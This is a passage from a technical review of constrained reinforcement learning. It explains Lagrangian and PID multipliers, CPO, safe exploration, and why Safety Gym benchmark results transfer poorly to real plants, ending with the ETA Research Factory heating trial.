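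Several methods from 2026 handle the probability more directly. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a batch of runs, ranks them from best to worst against the limit, and checks whether the run at a chosen percentile stays within it. With 1,000 runs and a tolerance of 1%, the 990th run has to be within the limit, and Policy B would almost certainly fail this check.

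Lu and Yi prove that chance constraints can be computationally hard without requiring a comparably large amount of data. Their proof assumes a planner that can solve the underlying optimisation, but they do not claim that it runs efficiently. Halving the safety margin (the gap between the permitted violation probability and the policy's own) quadruples the number of samples needed to certify the policy. Their method also rounds costs up and budgets down, so it can reject a safe policy whose total cost often lands just under the limit.

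In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended constrained training to limits on the probability of a violation and ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their theory includes a formula for the number of simulated episodes each update needs. If the tolerated error is 0.01, the chance of exceeding it is 1% per update, and no single episode's estimate exceeds 1 in size, estimating the violation probability takes about 120,000 episodes. Estimating how that probability changes with each of 100,000 network parameters takes about 35 billion. The formula is a worst-case bound and also applies to limits on averages. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all the theory's assumptions, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover the hardware runs, though their success is evidence for the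 method.

### Where the number comes from

Each of these formulas needs a number that engineers often struggle to supply. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators and product managers frequently take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. Operating records help little because they are likely to contain very few violations. A motor's data sheet gives a maximum temperature but not how many seconds per day the motor may run hot, let alone a discounted count of those seconds.

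Some limits can be calculated from how long a part must last. If a bearing tolerates 100,000 hot seconds in total and has to last ten years, the daily limit is about 27 seconds. A chance constraint can be calculated from an acceptable frequency of violations. One violation in ten years means a daily probability of about 0.03%. The 1% in the table would allow three or four violations a year, even though it sounds cautious. Both calculations are simple, but they need information about the machine that the person training the policy may not have.

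*Budgeted* formulations let the engineer choose the limit after training. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy takes the cost budget as an input and, at each step, outputs an action and the budget for the next step. One round of training therefore covers a range of limits, and the engineer can plot performance against the limit and look for the point where further violations add little reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires produced such a curve for their simulated car without retraining. They also point out that earlier budgeted methods limit only the expected cost, whereas their policy tracks the cost actually incurred.

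The curve helps a control engineer and a plant manager negotiate because both can look at it. But it shows only how much performance is lost with a tighter limit, so somebody still has to know what the violations do to the machine.

Another option is to infer the constraint from the behaviour of skilled operators, an approach that *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that these methods typically assume the experts satisfy the constraints and maximise reward. But real operators have habits, and if they always keep the chilled water at 43°F because their predecessors did, an algorithm may infer a limit of 43°F for a plant that could safely run at 45°F.

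### When the limits cannot all be met

A plant has many limits, and sometimes no policy satisfies them all. On a very hot day with one chiller under repair, a cooling plant may be unable to keep its water below 45°F without starting another chiller too soon or drawing more power than the site allows. The CMDP then has no solution, and its definition doesn't specify which limit to relax.

Many methods assume that the limit can be met. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tracks the remaining budget and guarantees that every policy in its permitted set meets the expected-cost limit, provided that the limit is achievable. Yu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that some policy meets the limit by a known margin. Lu and Yi's algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED" if it cannot certify any policy, which may mean that the limit is unachievable or only that the algorithm had too little data. The method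 that Mestres and colleagues use ignores reward and only reduces the violation at any step where its update has no solution.

*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes a more deliberate way to loosen limits, developed for prediction rather than control. It adds a slack $\zeta$ to each limit, applies a penalty $h(\zeta)$ to the slack, and loosens the limits until the gain from loosening them further equals the added penalty. This spreads the relaxation sensibly across the limits. But the designer has to choose $h$, and so still has to decide how heavily to penalize violations, a question the facility managers at the cooling plants found hard to answer.

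A limit can also be achievable at first and become impossible to meet later. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with emergency braking under a constraint that covers only the next step. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it decides ten times a second, it covers only 2 metres per step. When it is 30 metres from an obstacle, continuing at the same speed still satisfies "do not hit the obstacle in the next step", although a collision is already unavoidable. A usable per-step constraint would cap the car's speed according to its distance from the obstacle, and the engineer needs to know how well the brakes work to specify that cap.

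## Why constrained training is hard to make work

Most constrained RL algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy that keeps a cost within a numerical limit set by an engineer. Developers can add a multiplier to almost any RL algorithm, but the cost tends to swing above and below the limit, and settings that work on one task often fail on another.

### The Lagrangian method step by step

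The method combines return and cost into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect data.
2. Estimate its return $J_R$ and its cost $J_C$.
3. Adjust the policy to increase $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, with λ held fixed.
4. Set λ to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(J_C - d))$, where η is a small step size.

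Step 3 is ordinary RL with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, so any standard algorithm can do it. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint.

Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. Five invented costs show the arithmetic:

| Round | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0.60 |
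| 4 | 10 | −15 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 5 | −20 | 0.25 |

In round 3 the cost is exactly at the limit, but λ is at its peak, so the penalty keeps pushing the cost down. By round 5 the policy is far more cautious than the limit requires and has given up reward unnecessarily. Two more rounds at a cost of 5 would take λ to 0.05 and then to 0, at which point the cost no longer affects training. The cost can then climb past 25 before λ starts to rise.

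The lag arises because λ adds up past violations, so it depends on the whole history of the cost and only weakly on its present value. Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out the connection in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. In their training runs, λ rose and fell a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, which is the typical symptom of a badly tuned integral controller.

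They also give an equation for the swings, building on work by Platt and Barr from 1988. For a constraint that must hold with equality, and for very small steps, the policy's parameters $x$ follow

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0.$$

Here $g$ is the cost minus the limit and α is the multiplier's learning rate. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The violation acts as the pull, and the matrix $A$, which depends on how return and cost curve as the parameters change, acts as the friction. If the friction opposes motion in every direction, the swings die out. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because its objective typically curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

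A larger step size makes the multiplier more responsive. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, increasing the step size shrank the swings and eventually removed them, but the robot also earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the multiplier jumping between extremes in response to noisy data. The proofs that the method converges assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, but when the multiplier is slow, training produces many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

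### PID multipliers

Stooke and colleagues replaced step 4 with a PID controller:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Δ is the current cost minus the cost limit, $I$ is the running sum of Δ (never allowed below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ set to zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

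With $K_P = K_I = 0.01$ and no derivative term, the five costs in the table give multipliers of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. The penalty is twice as strong as the ordinary method's at the first violation, and it is close to zero by the time the policy is too cautious. (In real training, the different multipliers would also have changed the costs.) If the cost then climbs from 5 to 20, which is still allowed, the ordinary method lowers λ from 0.25 to 0.20. With a derivative term of $K_D = 0.01$, the PID multiplier instead rises from 0.05 to 0.30 before the policy breaks the limit.

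The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where a robot crosses a floor to reach a goal while avoiding randomly placed hazards. The robots range from a point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and contact with a hazard adds to the cost. On four tasks, with four runs for each setting, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training at every integral gain below 0.1. Above that, the integral term acted fast enough to outweigh the proportional term.

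PID multipliers correct much of the lag and overshoot, but they add more settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. The right values for those settings also depend on the reward's units. For example, changing an energy-saving reward from kilowatt-hours to megajoules makes every reward 3.6 times larger, so all the gains must also be 3.6 times larger to keep training the same. Stooke and colleagues largely removed this problem by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Their learning curves then barely changed when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

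Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID multipliers remain fragile because their gains rarely carry over between tasks. Their method estimates how the cost drifts for reasons other than the multiplier, such as policy changes or random noise, and compensates for that drift. It also lowers the cost target gradually. If the cost is initially steady at 65 and the final target is 25, the target falls to about 54 after one time constant, 33 after three and 27 after five. The developer chooses the time constant.

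On simulated benchmarks, the best reported results are 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average cost. The gradual target deliberately permits violations early in training, which is sensible in a simulator but hard to accept on a physical machine. The recommended way to avoid trial-and-error tuning is to set the estimator's main gain above a calculated minimum, but that minimum depends on how strongly the unknown drift responds to the cost, which someone still has to estimate.

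### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't wait for a multiplier to catch up. It considers the limit afresh in every policy update:

1. Mark out a small region of policies close to the current one.
2. Predict from the data how return and cost would change within that region.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit.
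4. Check the result against the data, and shorten the step until it passes.

This fixes the lag. A mathematical bound on how much two nearby policies can differ gives CPO a near-guarantee that each new policy meets the limit, whereas a multiplier is meant to meet it only eventually. But CPO is a more complicated algorithm, and Stooke and colleagues describe the repeated shortening in the last step as time-consuming. CPO also depends on accurate estimates. If the measured cost is 24 with a standard error of 3, CPO treats the current policy as within a limit of 25, although there is more than one chance in three that it isn't.

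When Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym in 2019, they found that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. Achiam co-wrote both the CPO paper and the comparison, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates PID multipliers and most of today's alternatives. One of those, CRPO (2021), uses no multiplier. It improves the reward while the cost is under the limit and reduces the cost when the limit is broken.

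Multipliers can still work well as part of a suitable method, at least in simulation. The method by Moghimi and Ávila Pires, which trains a multiplier, beat every baseline by a large margin on all sixteen navigation tasks they tried in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They attribute much of the gain to penalising only the excess over the budget and tracking the cost so far.

### What the duality theorem promises

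The main theoretical argument for multipliers is a theorem from 2019 by Paternain and colleagues. For a given λ, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. It is never lower than the best return the limit permits, because a policy within the limit loses nothing to the penalty. The smallest value of $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on that return, and the difference between the two is the *duality gap*. The theorem states that the gap is zero:

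$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda(J_C(\pi) - d)\big] \;=\; \max_{\pi:\ J_C(\pi)\le d} J_R(\pi)$$

It requires bounded rewards and costs, at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and a maximisation over every possible policy, including randomised ones.

The two-speed machine from the discussion of average limits makes 100 parts a day at a cost of 10 in slow mode and 160 at a cost of 40 in fast mode, and its average cost is limited to 25. The Lagrangian is $100 + 15\lambda$ for the slow mode and $160 - 15\lambda$ for the fast one. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 2, where both equal 130. A policy that picks the mode by coin toss each morning also averages 130 parts a day, so the gap is zero. If the engineer forbids coin tosses, the best permitted policy is the slow mode, and the gap is 30 parts a day.

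Even with no gap, training may never settle on the right policy. Suppose λ starts at 1.95, η is 0.01, and step 3 finds the exact optimum each time. The fast mode is optimal at first, but its cost of 40 raises λ to 2.10, which makes the slow mode optimal. The slow mode's cost of 10 then lowers λ back to 1.95, and the cycle repeats forever. The cost averages 25 over training, but no single policy has a cost of 25. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets either a violation or 30 fewer parts a day than the limit allows.

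The multiplier λ has a similar jump, according to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the policy stays fixed, then even with a perfect cost estimate, the theoretically best λ is zero while the cost is under the limit and jumps to the largest allowed value as soon as the cost passes it. The small steps of the usual update soften the jump but introduce the lag, so the paper proposes an extra quadratic term that makes λ rise smoothly.

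A real training run also breaks the theorem's assumptions. A finite neural network can represent only some policies, and it may not be able to represent a mixture of two of them, which can reopen the gap. A larger network helps with that. Training also takes only a few steps towards the best policy before it changes λ, so, as Stooke and colleagues observe, λ can drift away from the right value even if it starts there. And step 4 uses an estimate of the cost, while the theorem concerns the true cost. The theorem shows that a suitable multiplier exists, but not that a particular training run will find it or end with a policy that meets the limit.

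### How sensitive training is to the multiplier

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the multiplier matters on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four on navigation and four on speed. For each task, the researchers trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each, and plotted the return achievable at each level of cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary update and the PID update at two cost limits per task. The study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours.

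The best multiplier varied greatly between tasks. Neither update rule was consistently better, and even within a single task, the better one depended on the cost limit. The shape of the curve helps to explain this, because the right value of λ is the slope at the limit, meaning the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost. For the machine with two speeds, the slope is 60 parts per 30 units of cost, or 2, at any limit between 10 and 40. On the benchmark tasks the slope changes along the curve, so tightening a limit from 25 to 10 may require a different multiplier and different gains. For the same reason, an algorithm's ranking at one limit is weak evidence of its ranking at another.

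Other recent experiments found similar sensitivity:

- *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest one that kept return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.
- *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with several constraints. Only a narrow range of gains, around $K_I = 0.001$, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. The paper suggests that the robustness found with one constraint can weaken when several constraints act on the same policy.
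- *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studied training while conditions change slowly and periodically. At certain rhythms the changes amplify the multiplier's own swings, as well-timed pushes do with a child's swing. In one test, only 2 of 50 runs with PID multipliers locked into the amplified cycle. But PID recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the lost performance, because the multiplier still followed the changing conditions up and down.

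The results with several constraints are the most worrying for industry. The cooling controller in the trials by Luo and colleagues had 24 limits on sensor readings. Training it with one PID multiplier per limit would mean choosing 72 gains, and the limits interact because the same pumps and chillers affect many of the readings.

A limit of zero, which an engineer would naturally write for a hard constraint, causes a different problem. Researchers using Safety Gym have commonly set the limit at 25, but *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set it to 0, and the Lagrangian methods became too unstable to earn a reasonable reward. The paper proposed a rival method, so the Lagrangian methods may not have been tuned as carefully as their developers would have tuned them. But the update rule also gives a reason to expect trouble. When $d = 0$, the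 cost can't be below the limit, so step 4 can raise λ but never lower it. Every accidental contact permanently increases the penalty, until avoiding hazards outweighs the task.

Some methods change what happens after a violation instead of adding a penalty for it. For example, in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) count less of the future reward after each violation, which sometimes makes a trained multiplier unnecessary.

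In a simulator, most of these problems waste time but do no damage. Developers can let the cost swing, save the policy at regular intervals and keep one that meets the limit. They should then test it on new episodes, because a search through many saved policies tends to pick those whose measured cost was low by luck. Learning the multipliers automatically can also save work. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compared learned multipliers with several fixed ones and found that the learned ones gave the lowest violation rate. Early in training, though, the controller followed the demand for power closely and broke its temperature limits, and it came within them only as the multipliers grew.

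### When the data contain few violations

Each update of λ uses a cost estimated from a limited number of episodes. Policy B in the motor example overheats the motor for 500 seconds on 5% of days, so its average cost is exactly at the limit of 25. Suppose each round of training simulates 20 days. About 36% of rounds will contain no bad days and give an estimate of 0. Another 38% will contain one and give 25, and the remaining 26% will give 50 or more. With η = 0.01, λ falls by up to 0.25 after a round with no bad days and rises by 0.25 after a round with two, even though the policy is the same. Halving the error in the cost estimate takes four times as many days. Moghimi and Ávila Pires periodically run separate episodes to estimate the cost for the multiplier, which is easy in a simulator but expensive on a real machine.

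Rarer violations make the estimate nearly useless. If a policy causes a collision in one episode out of 1,000, a batch of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none. The measured cost is then zero, and λ falls. If the batch does contain a collision, the estimated rate is at least 1%, ten times the true rate. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 episodes. At ten minutes each, that is almost two years of continuous operation.

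The policy also has to learn which actions lead to a violation. Most deep RL algorithms therefore train a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward or cost from the current state and action. Stooke and colleagues train one critic for reward and another for cost, because a single critic for the combined total would become outdated whenever λ changed.

A cost critic needs examples of the violations it is supposed to predict. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that even methods built around such critics require exposure to unsafe transitions. If the data contain only safe operation, the critic cannot learn to distinguish an action that is slightly too fast from a safe one. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because it produces fewer new failures for the critic to learn from. In a simulator, developers can start episodes close to a collision, or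 store old failures and reuse them, but on a real machine every new example requires another violation.

Developers can reduce the problem by choosing a cost that changes before anything goes wrong. For example, a motor's temperature is a better indicator of approaching danger than a signal that stays at 0 until the motor overheats. But limiting average temperature is not the same as limiting overheating, so developers have to work out how the two are related.

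### Learning on the real machine

Many guarantees for constrained RL apply only at convergence, when further training no longer changes the policy much. A run that broke its limit in the first 300 updates and respected it from then on would satisfy such a guarantee. Safe exploration asks for more. Every policy that the learner tries, from the first, must meet the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every episode } n$$

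This takes prior knowledge, and recent methods differ in what they assume. The method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) learns a model of the machine and requires each policy to meet the limit on many plausible versions of it. The method in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gradually extends a region of safe states. Lim and colleagues learn only from a policy that already stays among safe states.

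| | Vignola and colleagues | Murali and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | A policy that meets the limit with room to spare on every plausible version of the machine | A set of safe states | A policy that stays among safe states |
| Model of the machine | Approximate, with a known bound on its error | Exact | Not required |
| Smoothness | Required | Required, with a known maximum rate of change | Not required |
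| What stays within limits | Expected cost in every episode, with high probability | Every step, with high probability | Every state visited, if the starting assumption holds |

For many industrial plants, a safe starting policy is the easiest of these requirements to meet, because a conventional controller already runs the plant. The cooling plants, for example, had the Sequence of Operations. Lim and colleagues suggest training a network to imitate such a controller and adding random noise so that it tries new actions. But noise can push a safe controller into unsafe states, particularly if it normally runs close to a limit. Lim and colleagues concede that in practice their method allows a small probability of unsafe states, and that their assumption may be trivial to meet in some environments and challenging in others. A new type of robot, for example, may have no safe controller to imitate.

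Murali and colleagues use measurements at some states to infer whether nearby states are safe. Suppose a planetary rover measures a safety margin of 6 units at its present position, and an engineer assumes that the margin changes by at most 2 units per metre. If that assumption is right, every point within 3 metres is safe, and the rover can visit any of them that it can safely reach and leave. But if the true maximum is 4 units per metre, a point 3 metres away could be 6 units beyond the limit. If the engineer instead overestimates the maximum, the rover stays safe but has a smaller region to explore.

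Their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, with no violations and far less computation. They tested it on artificial grids and recorded data about Martian terrain, where the setup guarantees that each move takes the rover exactly where predicted. This assumption fails on a real rover because its wheels slip. The smoothness assumption can fail too, especially on machines that touch things. A gripper one millimetre from a glass exerts no force on it, but closing slightly too far can break the glass.

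Vignola and colleagues' method needs neither an exact model nor a finite set of states, and they report safe learning in simulation and on robot hardware. However, their guarantee covers only expected cost, so Policy B from the motor example could still pass. It also depends on a known bound on the model's error. If the model comes from a simulator, engineers must know how large the sim-to-real gap can be before they run the policy on the machine.

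The number of model versions the guarantee requires grows very quickly with the number of quantities in the machine's state. For an error bound of 2 in the paper's units and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires at least 14,000 versions for four quantities and more than 100 billion for twelve. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and find that far fewer versions are enough in practice. For larger problems, they also replace the type of model in their proof with a set of neural networks. These changes make the method practical, but the proof doesn't cover them, so the evidence that the method is safe on a complex machine comes from experiments.

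These requirements weaken the case for safe RL in industry. An engineer who has a safe controller and a model with a trustworthy error bound can give that model to MPC, which handles the limits directly. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have already built safe exploration on MPC, but object that this approach must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which takes a lot of computation. That matters for a robot that acts 50 times a second, but much less for a cooling plant that acts every five minutes.

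## Why benchmark results do not carry over to real operation

Researchers mostly test constrained RL on simulated robots that detect every hazard, receive an exact cost at every step and are reset every thousand steps. A real machine has no exact cost signal or regular resets, its sensors miss some hazards, and its parts wear. A policy that barely stayed within its cost limit in simulation can exceed that limit on the hardware.

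### What a benchmark robot senses and how it scores

In its release note, OpenAI presents *Safety Gym* (2019), the best-known benchmark, as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. Ray and colleagues built it with three robots (a point, a small car and a four-legged machine) and three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box). Each pairing of robot and task has an easy version without hazards and two versions with them, for a total of 18 constrained tests.

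Safety Gym's robots can carry ordinary instruments such as accelerometers and gyroscopes, but they sense their surroundings unrealistically well. Real lidar measures distances with laser light, and other software must then identify each object. In Safety Gym, each lidar sensor detects only one kind of object, so the robot cannot mistake a vase for a goal. By default, the sensor reads object positions from the simulator's records instead of tracing rays of light, so it can register an object even if another one stands in front of it.

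The cost is 1 at any step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone, moving a fragile vase or touching a moving obstacle, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues combined these into one constraint, so brushing against a vase adds the same cost as hitting a pillar at full speed.

The simulator ends each episode after 1,000 steps and starts the next with a new floor layout. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and the four-legged robot trained for 100 million steps. A cooling plant that acts every five minutes would take about 95 years to complete 10 million steps.

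Ray and colleagues score a training run on the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the *cost rate*, the average cost per step over all of training. They rank any policy that meets the cost limit above any that doesn't. They set the limit at 25, so a robot can spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe and still pass. They acknowledge that the cost rate hides instability, because a run with large swings in cost can have the same average as a steady one.

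*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark on newer software and added more robots, camera input, speed limits and a pair of robotic hands. One of the hand tasks assigns a cost whenever a finger joint that can turn 20 degrees each way turns more than 10 degrees. Like most costs in these benchmarks, this one is easy to compute and has no particular connection to damage.

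In their results, policies trained with a basic Lagrangian version of PPO had a final cost above the limit on 6 of 20 navigation tasks and at most 20% below it on another 4. The physics in these tests was the same as in training.

Recent papers still use these tasks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses them with a cost limit of zero. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the point and the car, whose observations contain 12 and 24 numbers, and ends episodes after 500 steps. At that length, a limit of 25 would allow violations 5% of the time, twice the share in the original benchmark, so papers with the same limit may impose different requirements.

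The benchmarks are still useful for comparing algorithms in a clean simulator. Ray and colleagues say their tasks are inspired by practical safety problems but are "not exact simulations of" them. A method that can't respect a limit in simulation is unlikely to do so on a plant, but success in simulation is only weak evidence that it would. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer well to complex real applications, and they leave the transfer of policies to physical robots for future work. A thesis from the University of Toronto, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, presents a suite called safe-control-gym that comes closer to hardware conditions. According to Ji and colleagues, the suite lets researchers disturb a robot's inputs, state and inertia.

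### What a working machine adds

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, list nine challenges that keep RL out of real systems. They also wrote a test suite that adds eight of the nine to standard simulated tasks, and a test that applies several at once.

| Challenge | Example from a cooling or heating plant | In the combined test? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the live system from little data | A controller that acts every five minutes collects about 105,000 steps a year | No |
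| Delays in sensing, acting or reward | Cooled water takes time to reach the sensor downstream | Yes |
| Many readings and settings | The cooling controller had 50 readings and 12 settings | Yes |
| Constraints | The same controller had 24 limits on sensor readings | No |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Pipes clog and pumps lose efficiency | Yes |
| Several goals, or a vague reward | Energy cost competes with comfort and wear | No |
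| Fast decisions | Easy at five-minute intervals, hard for a robot that acts 50 times a second | Yes |
| Learning from old records | The old controller's logs contain few violations | No |
| Explaining decisions | Operators need to find the cause of a failure | No |

Constraints are especially hard to apply to conditions that nobody can observe directly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that these include the wear on a robot's joints, the build-up in a pipe and, often, a sensor failure. The Safety Gym simulator supplies the cost signal, but on a plant somebody has to build it from the available sensors. If no sensor measures the damage, the algorithm has nothing to constrain. A faulty sensor can also give normal readings while the machine is outside its limit.

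Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies in unmodified simulators, then tested them after changing a single physical property, such as the friction of the ground or the length of a robot's thigh. Many of the policies failed completely. The experiment tests transfer directly, using the altered simulator in place of the real machine.

For the combined test, they trained policies with the difficulties already present. At the easy level, observations and actions arrive three steps late, rewards arrive ten steps late, and sensors are slightly noisy. A sensor occasionally sticks or drops out for one step, and one dimension or property of the machine varies slightly between episodes. Each of these alone barely reduced performance. The combination was much harder, as these average scores (out of 1,000) for a leading algorithm called D4PG show:

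| Task | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid walker | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

These scores are not a forecast for industry. The algorithms had no special provision for delays or faults, and even a simple one, such as giving the policy its recent history, can help. The drop in performance also depends on the type of machine. The four-legged walker has more sensor readings than the humanoid but is naturally more stable, and its performance fell far less. Control errors matter less in a hot water tank than in either robot, because the tank changes slowly and doesn't have to stay balanced.

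The scores also measure only reward. The combined test leaves out constraints, and in the separate experiment on constraints, the learner ignored them while the researchers counted how often it violated each one. Constraint violations probably get worse in the same way as reward, because a policy that receives observations three steps late will also detect hazards three steps late. But the suite's published results don't show how constrained algorithms would perform.

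Sensors that stuck at their last value did less harm than sensors that dropped out and sent a default value, although the policy lost the same information in both cases. This is probably because the last reading is usually still roughly right. In real systems, software that holds the last good reading when a signal disappears may therefore be an easy improvement, as long as it also raises an alarm.

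### The heating trial at the ETA Research Factory

The Technical University of Darmstadt uses its ETA Research Factory to test control methods on real industrial energy equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in which a learned controller ran the factory's high-temperature heating network for three days.

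Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes heat alone. A storage tank lets the plant produce heat when electricity prices are favourable and use it later. A separate buffer tank sits between the equipment that produces heat and the equipment that uses it. The supply water should be 70°C during production and 55°C when the network heats only the building.

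The engineers trained the policy with PPO and no explicit constraints. Every three minutes, it chose one of three settings for each heat and power unit, the boiler and the storage tank, which gives 81 combinations. Each unit and the boiler could be off or run at one of two temperatures, and the tank could discharge, idle or charge.

Three mechanisms dealt with the plant's limits:

- *Action masking* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The mask enforced a minimum run of three hours, or 60 steps, for the heat and power units.
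- The reward combined the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance with weighted deductions for temperature errors, switching equipment on, short runs and ending an episode early. The engineers used the existing rule-based controller as a reference for the weights.
- The rule-based controller served as a fallback. It took over if the middle of the buffer tank left a range of 45 to 85°C (40 to 85°C in building mode), and the policy resumed once the temperature was back in range.

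The agent was trained on a detailed physical model calibrated with plant data. In a two-day check, the model's total electricity figure was off by 6% and its gas figure by 5%. Several calibrated values ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements.

| | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, plant | RL, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (days) | 90 | 90 | 3 | 3 |
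| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply-temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In the simulator, RL cut operating cost by 18% compared with the rules and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. On the plant, RL cost about 4% more than the rules and had more than three times the temperature shortfall, although its emissions were still slightly lower. By its own reward measure, RL's total loss was 27% smaller than the rules' loss in the simulator but about three times the rules' loss on the plant.

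The units' run times held up in transfer, with a mean well above three hours. RL almost matched the rules on this measure, though it had been far from doing so in the simulator. The run-time limit may have held when the supply temperature did not because software can enforce a minimum run with a timer, regardless of the water temperature. Supply temperature depends on how the whole plant responds, which the policy had learned from an imperfect model. The fallback couldn't help much with the shortfall either, because it guarded a much looser limit of 45°C, and water several degrees too cool for production can still be far above that.

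In both settings, the policy also kept the storage tank constantly active, often switching between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. This steadied the temperatures but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest that the policy lacked forecasts, that the reward weights and delayed rewards did too little to encourage planning ahead, and that discounting undervalued later savings. At three minutes per step, even a discount factor of 0.999 would reduce the value of a saving one day ahead to about 62%.

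These explanations account for a mediocre strategy, but they don't explain why the same strategy beat the rules only in the simulator. Lademann and colleagues point to the simulator as the cause, though they don't identify which part of it was wrong.

The trial tested each controller for three days at one site. The researchers controlled the demand for heat and electricity but not the tanks' starting temperatures, and a tank that starts hot contains heat that was paid for before the test. This could easily account for a difference of 0.3 ct/kWh, even though the measures adjust for differing conditions. The rise in the shortfall is harder to explain this way. The site is also a research facility, and Lademann and colleagues expect further technical and organisational problems in a commercial factory.

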